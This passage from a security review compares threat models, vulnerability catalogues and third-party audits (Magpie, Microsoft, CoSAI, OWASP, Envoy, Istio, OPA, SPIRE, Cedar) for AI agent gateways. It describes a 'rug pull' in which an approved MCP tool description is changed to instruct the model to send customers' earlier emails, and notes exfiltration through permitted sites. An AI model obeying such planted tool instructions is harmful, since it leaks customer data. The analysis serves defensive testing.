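There is some evidence that written exclusions help. *Not a security issue* (May 2026) describes an AI scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The scanner found a function that could crash because it called itself without a limit, and it produced a working demonstration. It then demoted the finding on its own because curl's published policy excludes attacks that require control of the user's configuration. *Not a security issue* reports fewer worthless findings than in comparable scans of projects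 without such a policy. This is one person's impression from a few scans, but the mechanism is plausible.

Magpie's maintainers wrote the threat model for their own project, and a member of its management committee answered the open questions on the record in November 2026. They wrote it for one commit, a fixed state of the source code, in development version 0.9.0. The last release was 0.1.0, so the model's promises may not apply to it.

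Apache Magpie lists nine trust boundaries. Five come from the earlier STRIDE model and separate:

- untrusted text from the agent
- the agent from the private tracker of security reports
- that tracker from the public code
- the period before an advisory from the period after it
- the agent's machine from outside services

The other four concern software distribution, configuration, other companies' models, and the "enforcement layer", the programs outside the agent's sandbox that decide whether its commands may run. The enforcement layer boundary is the most relevant to an agent gateway. The maintainers treat everything the agent can write, including commands and files, as untrusted input to that layer.

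The core of the model is a list of 36 properties that Magpie promises and 17 that it disclaims. One disclaimer is that the component that restricts network access filters traffic by destination without inspecting the contents, so an agent could still send data out through a permitted site. The maintainers tag each claim as coming from the project's documentation, a maintainer's answer, an assumption or an inference from the code. Only a claim from documentation or a maintainer can justify closing a report.

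When a report arrives, a triager works through nine steps in a fixed order and stops at the first that applies. Seven of them can close the report, for instance because the component is unsupported, the attacker is out of scope or the property is disclaimed. The triager then checks whether the report shows a violation of a promised property, which makes it valid. If nothing fits, the threat model has a gap and the maintainers have to revise it.

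In the maintainers' worked example, a Magpie tool sends a credential to GitLab, a code-hosting service, and an attacker on the network answers with a redirect to another host. The tool follows the redirect and sends the credential there. A report of this flaw is valid and of critical severity, because the component is supported, the attacker is in scope, no disclaimer applies, and Magpie promises that eight named tools never forward credentials to another site on a redirect.

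That promise is based on the tools' documentation, and the threat model includes no test for it. A reviewer can test it with a local server that redirects the request and records what arrives. Support for other promises varies. An automated check runs on every proposed change to Magpie's shipped security settings. When someone installs a pinned version of the framework, the agent is supposed to check that the version hasn't changed, but no code enforces this.

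When there are so many grounds for closing a report, an overly broad disclaimer can hide a real flaw. The maintainers checked for this by comparing the draft with about 40 past issues, code changes and scanner alerts. Three of the draft's claims would have led them to close reports of problems that the project had in fact fixed. One of these claims listed the development tools as unsupported, although one tool had allowed files outside the sandbox to be read through links. The maintainers narrowed all three claims, and two more after a review.

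This backtest is good evidence that the danger is real, but weaker evidence that the final wording is right, because the maintainers adjusted the threat model until the same items came out correctly. A new set of reports would be a fairer test. Attackers can also target the threat model itself. Apache Magpie lists the threat that a reporter plants a comment to get a whole class of flaws added to the known non-findings, which the triager checks first.

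### One threat under all three plans

Suppose a company approves its issue tracker's MCP server, which offers a tool described as opening a ticket. A month later, the server sends a new description that adds an instruction for the model to include the customer's earlier emails. A rule that permits the tool by name still permits it, because the name hasn't changed, even though nobody has approved the new description. A gateway can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of each approved description and withholding the tool if its description no longer matches, until someone approves the new text.

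Microsoft's threat model has no entry for this threat, although the boundary is obvious. Tampering seems the closest category, though Microsoft's example of it concerns policies, logs or software that someone alters in transit or in storage, and here the server's rightful owner may have made the change. If the emails reach the wrong people, the threat is also information disclosure. STRIDE helps a modeller think of these harms, but none of its categories prompts the modeller to consider what may change between approval and use.

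The toolkit does have a defence, although a reader of the threat model alone would probably conclude otherwise. Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a separate self-assessment, describes a fingerprint comparison that flags any tool whose definition has changed since registration, and it names the source file. A reviewer should still check whether flagging a tool also stops the agent from using it.

A remote server can change its description without anyone installing anything. Huang's closest entries to this are malicious plugins, malicious skills and a poisoned registry of skills. Their mitigations are mostly to scan code before it loads or check where it came from, but a scan would have no new code to check when only the description changes. The problem spans three layers, since the server belongs to the ecosystem layer, the model that reads the description to the first, and the resulting tool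 call to the third. No entry covers the whole event, and the related entries are rated from Medium to Critical.

The most specific answer is in Magpie's model. Its dependency list shows that two of Magpie's MCP servers track the latest source code instead of a pinned version, so their descriptions can change with any update. When a project fetches a third-party skill by version tag, Magpie promises that the installation stops if the tag no longer points to the approved code, but it makes no such promise for the two servers.

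The triager would probably close a report of a changed description in one of these servers as a failing dependency, unless the change broke one of the promises about credentials or enforcement. A disclaimer directly covers malicious servers that users add themselves. The new description presumably also counts as external content, which the agent must never treat as an instruction. But the language model has to follow that rule, and Apache Magpie disclaims any guarantee that it will.

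A company that reads this model carefully learns that it should pin the two servers itself. The risk is that someone sees "out of model" on a closed report and concludes that the behaviour is harmless.

### Shared catalogues

A catalogue written for MCP makes a threat like this harder to miss. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a white paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts 34 numbered threats into twelve categories and three tiers. The paper is still a draft, although CoSAI's governing board approved it on 8 January 2026 and OASIS Open announced it on 27 January in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026). Seven of the threats are specific to MCP, eight are known threats that take a different form there, and 19 are conventional, so a reviewer can test more than half of the list with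 established methods.

CoSAI argues that MCP needs its own threat model because existing frameworks, including MAESTRO, assume that components behave predictably, whereas a language model acts on whatever text it reads. That criticism seems unfair to MAESTRO, at least as Huang uses it, since his first layer largely concerns attackers who manipulate the model. A stronger reason for a separate threat model is that it names mechanisms specific to MCP, such as the negotiation that determines which tools an agent can use.

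CoSAI calls a change after approval a "rug pull" and lists it under missing integrity controls. Its proposed controls for that category include cryptographic signatures and remote attestation, which uses hardware to prove what code a server is running. Both help against an impostor, but they would not stop a server's real operator from signing a new description that the customer has never seen. The customer therefore still needs a record of what it approved.

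The other two catalogues come from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers agents generally, whatever protocol they use. John Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work, said in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement that the list was grounded in real attacks and mitigations. Because the list is broad, it suits a gateway that carries model requests and messages between agents as well as MCP traffic, which a list of MCP risks would not fully cover.

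The OWASP MCP Top 10 is narrower and less settled. It is still in beta release and pilot testing, the third of five phases. Its closest risk to a tool description that changes after approval is MCP03, tool poisoning, which covers any compromise of the tools, plugins or outputs that a model depends on. OWASP's summary doesn't mention the moment of approval, so a reviewer could fairly report having tested MCP03 after testing only a tool that was malicious from the start.

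The use of evidence in these lists is also changing. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a new edition of its older list for language-model applications. The list's founder, Steve Wilson, said the project had tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents.

### Coverage on paper

A common objection to these catalogues is that a vendor can map its product to every risk without showing anything about how the product behaves. Microsoft's self-assessment against the MCP Top 10 is a good test of this objection, partly because Microsoft states that the document is neither a certification nor an outside audit. Microsoft counts seven of the ten risks as fully covered and three as partly covered.

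Further down, a second table rates the toolkit's packages for five programming languages. It rates all five as only partly covering supply-chain attacks and command injection, which the summary lists as "covered". Context over-sharing, also listed as "covered", has strong coverage in only one package. Microsoft explains that the summary includes proxies and other services outside the packages. Both tables may therefore be accurate, but a company that installs only a package gets less protection than the headline figure suggests.

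Some of the listed controls also fit their risks poorly. The supply-chain risk OWASP describes is a compromised dependency that changes how an agent behaves. For this risk, Microsoft lists a component inventory and automated code scanning, which are relevant, but also signatures on tool calls. A malicious dependency inside the signing program might be able to use the signing key and produce valid signatures.

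Under privilege escalation, Microsoft describes a list of permitted tools, with everything else blocked. But it warns in its threat model that the toolkit allows every action by default when no policies are loaded. Whether an installation is "covered" may therefore depend on a setting that the mapping's summary leaves out.

On this evidence the objection is mostly right, but a shared vocabulary does make different reviews comparable. If the changed tool description has a common name, a buyer can ask each vendor the same question about it. Otherwise the buyer might not notice that Microsoft's defence appears in a different document from its threat model, that Huang's nearest entries concern installation, or that Magpie leaves two servers unpinned.

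The terms used in threat catalogues for agent software are not yet fully consistent. Microsoft's mapping, last updated in April 2026, lists MCP06 as "Intent Flow Subversion", while OWASP now calls it "Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads". CoSAI puts rug pulls under integrity controls but also mentions them in a threat it files under network isolation. Other catalogues divide the field differently, and the *MCP-38 Threat Taxonomy* (2026) has 38 categories. Two reviewers could therefore test the same property and report it under different labels, or use the same label for different tests.

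The labels are still useful as an index. A mapping is much more informative if each row gives the catalogue edition, the product version and settings, and the test with its result. For MCP03, the row could record that the reviewer changed an approved tool description on a test server and the gateway withheld the tool until someone approved it again. Another reviewer could then repeat the test on a different gateway, even if its vendor uses another name for the threat.

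## Commissioned code audits of Envoy and Istio

Envoy Gateway's threat model does not cover flaws in the code, which were left to auditors. Outside firms have audited the Envoy proxy, which carries Envoy Gateway's traffic, and Istio, a service mesh that secures traffic between services. Istio's control plane, istiod, configures Envoy proxies called sidecars, each running next to one service. Neither project is an agent gateway, but both check callers, apply rules and forward requests, and their audit reports are public.

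The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Envoy and Istio, requires a project to publish an outside audit before it can graduate to the foundation's top level. The project must also address all critical vulnerabilities, according to the rule quoted in Cormack's *Inside the CNCF Project Security Reviews*. CNCF offers to pay for the audits, and Envoy's was the first to finish (eWeek, 2018). CNCF's chief operating officer, Chris Aniszczyk, told eWeek that Envoy had already had private audits and that the purpose this time was to publish the results. None of the three audits compared below reported a critical vulnerability, so the rule did not itself require any repairs.

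### Three reports side by side

Heiderich, Wege and colleagues' *Pentest-Report Envoy Proxy 02.2018* (2018) describes the Berlin firm Cure53's audit of Envoy. Manning, Dileo and colleagues' *Istio Security Assessment* (2020) covers NCC Group's audit of Istio. Korczynski and Korczynski's *Istio Security Audit* (2023) covers a second audit of Istio, which their firm, Ada Logics, carried out in September and October 2022.

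| | Envoy, 2018 | Istio, 2020 | Istio, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Linux Foundation | Google | CNCF, with OSTIF as organiser |
| Version | One commit | 1.6.5, with one commit for each of three repositories | Three repositories, no single commit |
| Effort | 20 days, eight testers | 50 person-days, four consultants | Two auditors, person-days not stated |
| Access | Public source code, a running instance | Source code, Google's Istio experts, test clusters that the consultants built | Source code, weekly meetings with maintainers, some internal records |
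| Methods | Code reading, then live testing | Architecture and configuration review, code reading, live testing | Threat model, code reading, fuzzing, review of earlier repairs and of the build process |
| High | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Medium | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Low | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Informational | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Retest | Time reserved for it, no results in the report | None in the report; Ada Logics reviewed the repairs in 2022 | All 11 marked as repaired in the summary, one marked "No" in its own entry |

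Cure53's 20 days were almost certainly person-days shared among the eight testers, since the whole project took place in February and the report is dated 27 February. Twenty person-days is less than half the effort NCC Group put into Istio.

The severity counts are not comparable across firms. One of NCC Group's four High findings is a lack of security documentation, which another firm might have listed as a recommendation. The firms also rated problems with Envoy's admin interface differently, partly because the attacks differ. Cure53 found that the interface had no authentication and accepted commands without checking that an administrator had meant to send them, and rated this High. NCC Group found that Istio's sidecars exposed the interface to the program running next to them, and rated this Low.

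The admin interface was also the source of Cure53's only High finding. The maintainers had asked the testers to give it low priority because they did not expect it to be a viable target, and later asked them to ignore it altogether. The Envoy Gateway flaw exposed the same interface seven years later. A buyer should check whether any component was removed from scope partway through an audit, and who requested the removal.

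Cure53's description of its coverage is also hard to reconcile with its findings. The testers write that they paid special attention to the parsers for two databases, Redis and MongoDB, and found no way to cause a denial of service through either. Yet they list one flaw in the Redis parser and two in the MongoDB parser, all found in "a cursory inspection", and two of the three could exhaust memory. Cure53 probably wrote the coverage section before the last findings came in, but a reader who relied on that section alone would misjudge both parsers.

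### An overflow in Envoy's header code

When Envoy forwards a request over HTTP/1, it reserves a block of memory for each header and copies the header into it. Heiderich and colleagues found a function that could cause Envoy to copy more data than the block can hold.

The function added the length of the header's name, *k*, the length of its value, *v*, and 4 bytes for punctuation. It did so with 32-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after 2³² − 1. Envoy therefore reserved

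(*k* + *v* + 4) mod 2³² bytes.

The next function accepted a 64-bit size, large enough for the true sum, but the addition had already wrapped. If the total passed 2³² (about 4.3 billion), Envoy would reserve far too small a block and copy the header into it, overwriting adjacent memory.

A second check in the copying function should have stopped this by comparing the length of the data with the space left. But the developers had written the check as an assertion that the compiler may leave out of a released version, so it might have run in their tests but been missing from the program that operators ran.

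Cure53 rated the flaw Medium and called it potential. It did not demonstrate a request that triggers the flaw, and any sensible limit on header size would reject a header well before it was long enough to do so. Cure53 recommended detecting the wraparound at the addition itself. To test the repair, a reviewer can call the function with lengths just below and just above its limit and check that it refuses the larger ones. The test has to run on the release build, because a debug build would pass even without the repair.

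### Istio's open debug page

Pilot is the part of istiod that sends configuration to the sidecars. In version 1.6.5, anyone who could reach its network port could open its debug page without a password or token. Manning and colleagues found that the page showed addresses, routing policies and the configuration of each sidecar. A profiling tool, also on by default, could expose parts of the program's memory, which might include keys.

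Istio's control plane should give its configuration only to callers it has identified, but it served the page containing it to everyone. NCC Group rated this Medium and rated a related failure High because operators had no way to close the page. The consultants turned on `controlPlaneSecurityEnabled` and a policy that should have required both ends of a connection to prove their identity, but a program in a namespace that Istio did not manage could still open the page. Istio had changed the meaning of the setting between versions. According to its notes for version 1.5, communication would be secure by default when the setting was `false`.

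In July 2021, eleven months after the audit report, Poddar described the repairs on behalf of Istio's security group in *Announcing the results of Istio's first security assessment* (2021). Istio has secured all control plane communication by default since version 1.7. The debug page was still on by default in version 1.10, but operators could now disable it, and version 1.11 was due to require a valid Kubernetes token.

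He explained that stricter defaults can break existing installations when they upgrade, so the group delays the change for several releases to let users switch voluntarily. That is a fair concern for existing users, but companies that first installed Istio during the delay also got the weaker defaults. NCC Group had recommended a separate hardened profile, which Istio was still working on.

A reviewer of an agent gateway should use a program without credentials to request every page on the control plane's ports, and repeat the test after turning on each security setting. Every request for configuration should fail. Repeating the test matters because the reviewer can't tell whether a setting works without trying to get past it.

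### What the second Istio audit re-examined

One of the five goals of CNCF's 2022 audit was to review the repairs from 2020. Korczynski and Korczynski concluded that Istio had resolved all 18 issues, but they had little evidence for this. They found only one of the 18 mentioned in Istio's public repository. The internal records were incomplete, and everyone on the Istio team who had taken part in the first audit had left the project.

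Some findings were counted as "resolved" without a code change. Two of the High findings from 2020 let a tenant with rights in one namespace intercept requests meant for another. In one of them, the tenant could attach routing rules to another team's gateway because Istio did not check whether the tenant had any rights in that team's namespace. NCC Group recommended adding the check. According to Poddar, Istio instead documented how to configure gateways more strictly. For the other finding, Istio recommended an option that restricts gateways to their own namespace. An operator who kept the defaults could still be exposed to both. Envoy Gateway fixed a similar flaw, a missing check for a ReferenceGrant, in its code.

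NCC Group had also suspected that any sidecar might be able to obtain sensitive routing data about other namespaces, but ran out of time to check. None of the 11 issues from 2022 covers this. A buyer who commissions a second audit could list open questions from the first in its scope.

### What the second audit found that the first had not

Ada Logics' most consequential finding involved a missing limit on request size in Istio's control plane. The control plane had an option to serve two protocols on one port, which some managed Istio services used, including Google's. With that option on, the server read the whole first request of an unencrypted HTTP/2 connection into memory, however large it was, so one very large request could exhaust the memory.

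The documentation for Go, the programming language Istio uses, recommended a wrapper that caps the size of requests. The Istio maintainer John Howard found that the wrapper left part of an oversized request unread, and that the server would then read the rest as new HTTP/2 messages. The wrapper would have replaced a denial of service with request smuggling, in which a sender hides one request inside another. This is arguably worse for a gateway, because the hidden request may avoid the gateway's checks. Go's developers fixed the underlying flaw as CVE-2022-41721.

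The faulty repair would have passed a retest that sent one oversized request and checked that the server refused it. A better test sends an ordinary request on the same connection after the oversized request, and checks that the server either answers it correctly or has closed the connection.

NCC Group and Ada Logics also found different problems in the same function, which downloads installation packages. In 2020, NCC Group criticised it for letting every user of the machine alter the downloaded file. Istio had tightened those permissions by 2022, but Ada Logics criticised the function for not limiting the size of the download, which could fill the memory or the disk. The download call was already in the code that NCC Group had quoted. The function is part of the Istio Operator, an installation tool that accounted for several of the new issues and that the maintainers already knew was under-maintained.

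The second audit also covered the release pipeline. Ada Logics compared Istio's build process with SLSA, a set of requirements for trustworthy builds, then at version 0.1. Istio did well except on provenance, a record of which system built the software and from what source code. Istio did not produce this record, a gap that reviewing the gateway's code alone would not reveal. Users therefore could not check that a download came from the published code.

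The two lists of findings hardly overlap. NCC Group filed seven of its 18 findings under access controls and five under configuration, while Ada Logics classed five of its 11 as resource exhaustion. This fits how the firms worked, since NCC Group built clusters and acted as a tenant in them, and Ada Logics mostly read code. But the code had two more years of development before the second audit, and apart from the download function, it is unclear how many of the flaws found in that audit already existed in 2020.

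### The proxy that each scope left out

NCC Group's scope covered how Istio configures Envoy but excluded Envoy itself. Istio says it chose the scope of its 2022 audit in light of independent assessments of Envoy in 2018 and 2021. The 2021 assessment was narrow, however. A March 2026 copy of Envoy's project front page describes it as an audit of the fuzzing infrastructure. A 2023 project also dealt with fuzzers. Cure53's report therefore appears to be the only public audit of Envoy's code in general, and it covers one commit from early 2018.

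A company that buys an agent gateway built on Envoy, such as Envoy AI Gateway, could easily assume that someone else has recently audited the proxy. Its reviewers may not have time to audit Envoy themselves, but they should at least state the date of the last audit and the Envoy version it covered.

Istio's newest audit covers ztunnel, a smaller proxy written in Rust. According to Trail of Bits' *Istio Ztunnel Security Assessment* (2025), two consultants spent two engineer-weeks in December 2024 reviewing one commit, with full access to the source code. They found no significant flaws and described ztunnel's features as narrow and well defined. A clean result means more for a small program than for a large one, because auditors can examine a larger share of it. OSTIF wrote of "reasonable assurance" that Istio's whole ambient mode is secure, but ztunnel is only one component of that mode.

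### What fuzzing finds

Fuzzing tests code by using a program, the fuzzer, to feed it large amounts of partly random data. Korczynski's *Fuzzing audit results* describes how this exposes bugs and security issues. A person writes a harness that connects the fuzzer to the function under test, and the fuzzer can then run for months without supervision. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers this way for open-source projects.

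Istio already had 63 fuzzers before Ada Logics began its audit. Korczynski and Korczynski credit them with finding dozens of reliability problems and CVE-2022-23635, which let an attacker without credentials crash the control plane. Corgea, a security vendor, lists that flaw with a score of 7.5. Ada Logics wrote six more fuzzers, mainly for code that handles certificates and callers' identities. Together, the six ran about three billion times over some 675 hours. The audit report does not attribute any of its 11 findings to the new fuzzers.

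Other projects have had similarly uneven results. Ada Logics wrote 29 fuzzers for Knative, software for running programs on Kubernetes, and the fuzzers found one issue, in another project's code. Linkerd (2021), a service mesh whose proxy uses Rust, reported two minor bugs in the proxy and contrasted them with more than 30 bugs, mostly memory errors, in a project written in C. The comparison involves only two projects, but fuzzers probably find less in Rust programs, including agentgateway, because they are best at finding memory errors, which Rust mostly prevents.

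Fuzzers also need maintenance. X41 D-Sec's *X41 Reviewed and Improved Envoy Fuzzers* (2023) describes a Google-funded project on Envoy's fuzzers, which had reported many false positives and bugs with no effect on security. Some harnesses also had design faults. The number of fuzzers or hours alone is therefore weak evidence of how much code they tested usefully.

For an agent gateway, the bigger limitation is that a fuzzer normally detects only crashes, hangs and memory errors. It won't detect that the policy engine has permitted a call it should refuse unless the tester adds a check for the right answer. One method is to send each random request to both the gateway's parser and the upstream's, and report any request that they parse differently. For most agent gateways, testing for parser disagreement in this way matters more than another search for crashes.

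### A deny rule that never denied

NCC Group's report is dated 6 August 2020. On 11 August, Istio disclosed CVE-2020-16844, a flaw in its authorisation policies. According to Istio's *Security Bulletins*, the flaw affected versions 1.6 to 1.6.7, which include the audited version, 1.6.5.

Istio lets an operator write a policy that denies access to callers whose identity ends in a given string, such as "-test". For services that use plain TCP connections instead of HTTP, such a policy had no effect. CIRCL's *CVE-2020-16844 (GCVE-0-2020-16844)* says that "callers will never be denied access". The flaw scored 6.8 (Medium), presumably because it affected only one combination of settings. Tetrate, a vendor of Istio products, lists 1.5.9 and 1.6.8 as the fixed versions.

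NCC Group could have caught this flaw within its scope, but none of its 18 findings mentions it. Envoy itself was excluded, but Istio's use and configuration of Envoy was in scope, and the bulletin attributes the flaw to an incorrect Envoy configuration. One of the stated goals was to judge whether Istio's security features work as intended, and the consultants had running clusters on which to test the policies.

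A systematic test would have found it. Two actions (allow and deny), three ways of matching a name (exact, prefix and suffix) and two protocols (HTTP and TCP) give 12 combinations. For each one, the tester writes a policy, sends one request that matches and one that does not, and checks both outcomes against the policy. The work is dull, and an expert with limited days may reasonably prefer to look for something more surprising. A buyer who wants this test should name it in the scope or have the vendor automate it before the audit.

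This kind of flaw can recur. Corgea lists CVE-2026-39350, with a score of 5.4, in which Istio's policies handle dots in service account names incorrectly. The mistake is again in converting an operator's rule into a matching rule, although the affected code may be newer than both audits.

Other advisories are harder to use as evidence about an audit. Palo Alto Networks (2019) described three Envoy flaws from December 2019 and demonstrated a full bypass of Envoy's rules. CVE Find's *Envoy Proxy Envoy 1.13.7* lists CVE-2024-45806, which let outside clients manipulate headers that Envoy uses internally. Header handling was central to Cure53's scope in 2018, but the flaws do not show that Cure53 missed anything unless someone confirms that the faulty code was already in the audited commit.

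CVE-2020-16844 is firmer evidence because the affected versions include the audited one. It shows that experts with source code and live clusters can spend 50 person-days on an audit and still miss a complete failure of an in-scope security feature. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and nobody knows how many flaws remained in any of these projects.

An audit of this length is too little evidence for Poddar's claim that the absence of critical findings validated Istio's security review and its handling of vulnerabilities. The 18 findings are good evidence that those flaws existed in version 1.6.5, but the absence of a finding on deny rules turned out to mean very little, because the report does not list which combinations the auditors tried.

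## Reviews of access-control systems: Open Policy Agent, SPIRE and Cedar

Istio's deny rule failed even though the operator wrote it correctly, because another component had to act on it. Agent gateways divide the work similarly. Some leave access decisions to a general-purpose policy engine that others have already examined. For example, Amazon uses its authorisation language Cedar to control AI agents, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

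Cure53, the firm that audited Envoy, has also audited Open Policy Agent (OPA), a policy engine, and SPIRE, which issues identities to running programs. A gateway may depend on either system. Cedar's developers have mathematically proved parts of its design.

### Deciding and enforcing

In access control, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out that decision. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the split with a program for shared to-do lists. One line of the program calls Cedar to check whether the user may see a list, and returns "access denied" if not. Cedar is the decision point, and that line is the enforcement point. If a programmer forgets the line in one part of the program, Cedar cannot block access there.

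OPA only returns policy decisions, and the software that queries it has to block disallowed requests. The usual vocabulary obscures this distinction. For example, *OPA security self-assessment* (Narkar, 2019) describes OPA as enabling "unified, context-aware policy enforcement across the stack".

A gateway can enforce policy wrongly even when the policy engine works correctly. It may have a route that bypasses the engine, query the engine about the wrong caller (such as the user who opened the session instead of the one using it now), or alter the request after the query. In each case, the engine would still pass all its own tests. To find such flaws, a reviewer can record the gateway's query, the engine's decision and the request that reached the upstream, and check that all three match.

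### When the policy gives no answer

Suppose the support agent's gateway uses Cedar with two policies. One permits support agents to open tickets. The other forbids anyone to open a ticket in a project marked confidential. If *P* is the set of permit policies that a request satisfies and *F* the set of forbid policies that it satisfies, Cedar allows the request exactly when

*P* ≠ ∅ and *F* = ∅.

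The agent now tries to open a ticket in a project created before the company introduced the "confidential" field. The forbid policy fails with an error because the field is missing. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy that fails in this way. *P* therefore contains the permit policy, *F* is empty, and Cedar returns "allow". If the permit policy had read the missing field instead, *P* would have been empty and Cedar would have returned "deny". Cedar can therefore fail open or closed on the same error, depending on which kind of policy the error affects.

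Cedar returns a list of the policies that failed along with its decision, so the gateway can either forward every call that Cedar allows or refuse any call for which the list is not empty. If it refuses, one broken policy could block many agents at once. Refusing is still probably the better choice for most gateways, because people soon complain about blocked calls, whereas a forbid policy that has stopped working may go unnoticed for months.

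Cedar also has a validator, which checks policies against a schema that describes the data they use. If the schema marks the field as optional, the validator rejects a policy that reads the field without first checking that it exists. But if the schema marks the field as required and the old project's record lacks it, the validator accepts the policy and the error still occurs.

When the engine runs as a separate service, it may also fail to answer because it is down or slow. Kubernetes has this problem with Gatekeeper, which uses OPA to check proposed changes to a cluster. A setting determines whether Kubernetes refuses or allows a change when Gatekeeper does not reply. Trail of Bits' *OPA* (2020) lists ten findings from a two-week review, and the only one rated High is that the default installation used an insecure value for this setting.

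The gateway's programmers can write the check in two ways that look equivalent:

| Engine's answer | "Forward only if the answer is allow" | "Refuse only if the answer is deny" |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Forwards the call | Forwards the call |
| Deny | Refuses the call | Refuses the call |
| None | Refuses the call | Forwards the call |

Testing one permitted and one forbidden call does not show whether a gateway allows or blocks calls when policy evaluation fails. To test that, the reviewer has to stop the policy engine, delay its reply beyond the time limit, or remove a field that a policy reads. Such failures are realistic for agent gateways, since agentgateway has had policy expressions that failed open.

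### Cure53's audit of Open Policy Agent

Six Cure53 testers spent 18 days on OPA in August 2018, with funding from the Linux Foundation and CNCF. Heiderich, Wege and colleagues (2018) report in *Pentest-Report Open Policy Agent 08.2018* that the testers first read the source code and documentation, then attacked a local installation and a three-machine reference setup provided by OPA's maintainers. The testers also used OPA's control panel, which was outside the scope, to learn how people deploy the engine.

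The testers reported one High, three Medium and two informational findings. They classed two of the six as vulnerabilities and the rest as general weaknesses. Their report also lists many attempts that found nothing, which NCC Group's report on Istio did not do for its policy tests. But these entries are fairly vague. One mentions "a number of tests" of whether a caller could get around the policy rules, without identifying the rules or the requests.

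The most instructive finding for a gateway is OPA-01-001, which Cure53 rated Medium. OPA's tutorial showed how to use OPA to control which users of a machine could run commands as administrator. The policy allowed members of an "admin" group to do so, and OPA stored the list of members. By default, anyone who could reach OPA over the network could change that list. An ordinary user could therefore join the group and gain full control of the machine.

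In this attack, OPA correctly evaluates the policy and the machine correctly enforces the decision, but an unauthorised person can change the data on which the decision rests. Cure53 recommended clearer documentation and, preferably, authentication by default. It also suggested that OPA accept connections only from its own machine unless an operator chose otherwise. A reviewer can test for the flaw by trying to change every policy and data set with an ordinary user's access. Every attempt should fail, and a request that the engine refused beforehand should still be refused afterwards.

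The High-rated finding was that OPA's query page displayed user input without sanitising it. An attacker could craft a link that ran a script in an administrator's browser. Heiderich and colleagues noted that this would be especially useful to an attacker when combined with OPA-01-001, because someone who could not reach OPA directly could reach it through the administrator's browser.

OPA-01-003 concerned a token authentication setting that gave no protection by itself. When an operator turned it on, OPA only read the token and passed it on for use in policies. OPA refused requests only if the operator also turned on a separate authorisation setting. Cure53 recommended explaining this in the documentation. Cormack drew the more useful lesson that software should report an error for such a configuration, or do whatever would surprise the user least. The test for Istio's open debug page would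 also catch this if the reviewer turns on each security setting separately.

Insecure installations persisted after the audit. Trend Micro's *What exposed OPA servers can tell you about your applications* reports 389 vulnerable OPA servers found exposed to the internet in 2022. That is few for software with over 130 million downloads, but a search of the public internet cannot find servers reachable only from a company's own network, where an injected agent might run.

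OPA's current security policy excludes vulnerabilities that require the server's authentication and authorisation to be turned off, because OPA does not protect its interfaces in that state. The maintainers would presumably close OPA-01-001 as out of scope today, so a company that runs OPA behind its gateway has to test its own installation.

Cure53 also warned that flaws in the application that calls OPA could let an attacker bypass the policy checks. It had examined only very simple example applications, and expected such flaws to be more likely in complex ones. CVE-2026-26205, listed in the catalogue of published flaws *Open Policy Agent* and dated February 2026, fits this warning. The plugin that connects OPA to Envoy misread paths containing a double slash, so a policy could check a different path from the one requested. The plugin was not in Cure53's stated scope, so this was not a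 failure of the audit. A reviewer who compares the gateway's parser with the upstream's should include paths with double slashes to catch this kind of disagreement.

### Cure53's audit of SPIRE

A policy engine can make correct decisions about a caller only if the caller's identity is genuine. SPIRE gives workloads (running programs and services) certificates that identify them. A central server issues the certificates, and a helper program on each machine distributes them to the workloads there. SPIRE's developers call this helper an agent, but it is unrelated to AI. SPIRE follows the SPIFFE specifications, which define the format of these identities.

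A CNCF advisory group had recommended an audit of SPIFFE/SPIRE because other services' security depends on it (CNCF TAG-Security, *SPIFFE/SPIRE Joint Security Assessment*). Cure53 completed the audit in early 2021. According to CNCF's *Open sourcing the SPIFFE SPIRE security audit* (2021), it covered the project's general security and source code, and included a penetration test of a deployment. CNCF does not say how many days the audit took. It reports no Critical flaws, one High and one Medium vulnerability, and some smaller weaknesses such as outdated third-party libraries. Cure53 had also classed one High and one Medium finding in OPA as vulnerabilities, but the matching counts are weak evidence of how the two systems compare.

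The High finding was CVE-2021-27098. SPIRE's server should issue certificates to a helper only for identities that the helper may distribute, but it did not check this properly. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-27098* (2021) describes how an attacker with a valid helper certificate could send specially crafted requests to an old interface and obtain a certificate for another identity. The attacker could obtain only identities from the same trust domain, the group of systems that share one issuing authority.

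If a gateway relied on these certificates, its policy engine would apply its rules correctly but to the wrong program's identity. The maintainers fixed the flaw in five release lines, from 0.8.5 to 0.12.1. A reviewer can test the fix by enrolling two helpers with different identities and having each request the other's identity through both the current and the old interface. An auditor with limited time might be tempted to skip the old interface because the maintainers were already phasing it out. The same risk applies to the older MCP version that agentgateway still supports.

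The Medium finding concerned one of SPIRE's methods for identifying machines on Amazon's cloud, which could build an identity from a label attached to the machine. NVD's *CVE-2021-27099 Detail* attributes the flaw to the way SPIRE normalised the resulting path. In some configurations, someone who controlled the label could obtain any identity in the trust domain. According to VMware's *SPIFFE/SPIRE and the Value of a Comprehensive Security Audit*, written by people who help maintain SPIRE, the finding drew attention to ambiguities in the standards that SPIFFE builds on. The project spent several months tightening its own specification, partly to prevent the same problem in other software that follows SPIFFE.

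The maintainers thought they would not necessarily have found either vulnerability themselves. This supports outside audits, although the project is describing its own audit. The maintainers also let operators disable the fix for the Medium-severity vulnerability while adjusting their deployments, so running a fixed version does not prove that the fix is active. A retest has to attempt the original misuse on the actual installation.

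In *SPIRE validation bypass* (September 2025), the independent researcher oblivionsage reported another flaw, a check on the length of an identity that had no effect. The maintainers rated it Low because only an operator could set a name long enough to matter. A test with one overlong name would have caught the flaw, and such tests are easy enough to write for every limit that a gateway is supposed to enforce.

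### How Cedar's developers check its code

Cedar's developers use a method they call verification-guided development. In outline, they:

1. write a short model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs
2. prove that the model has certain properties
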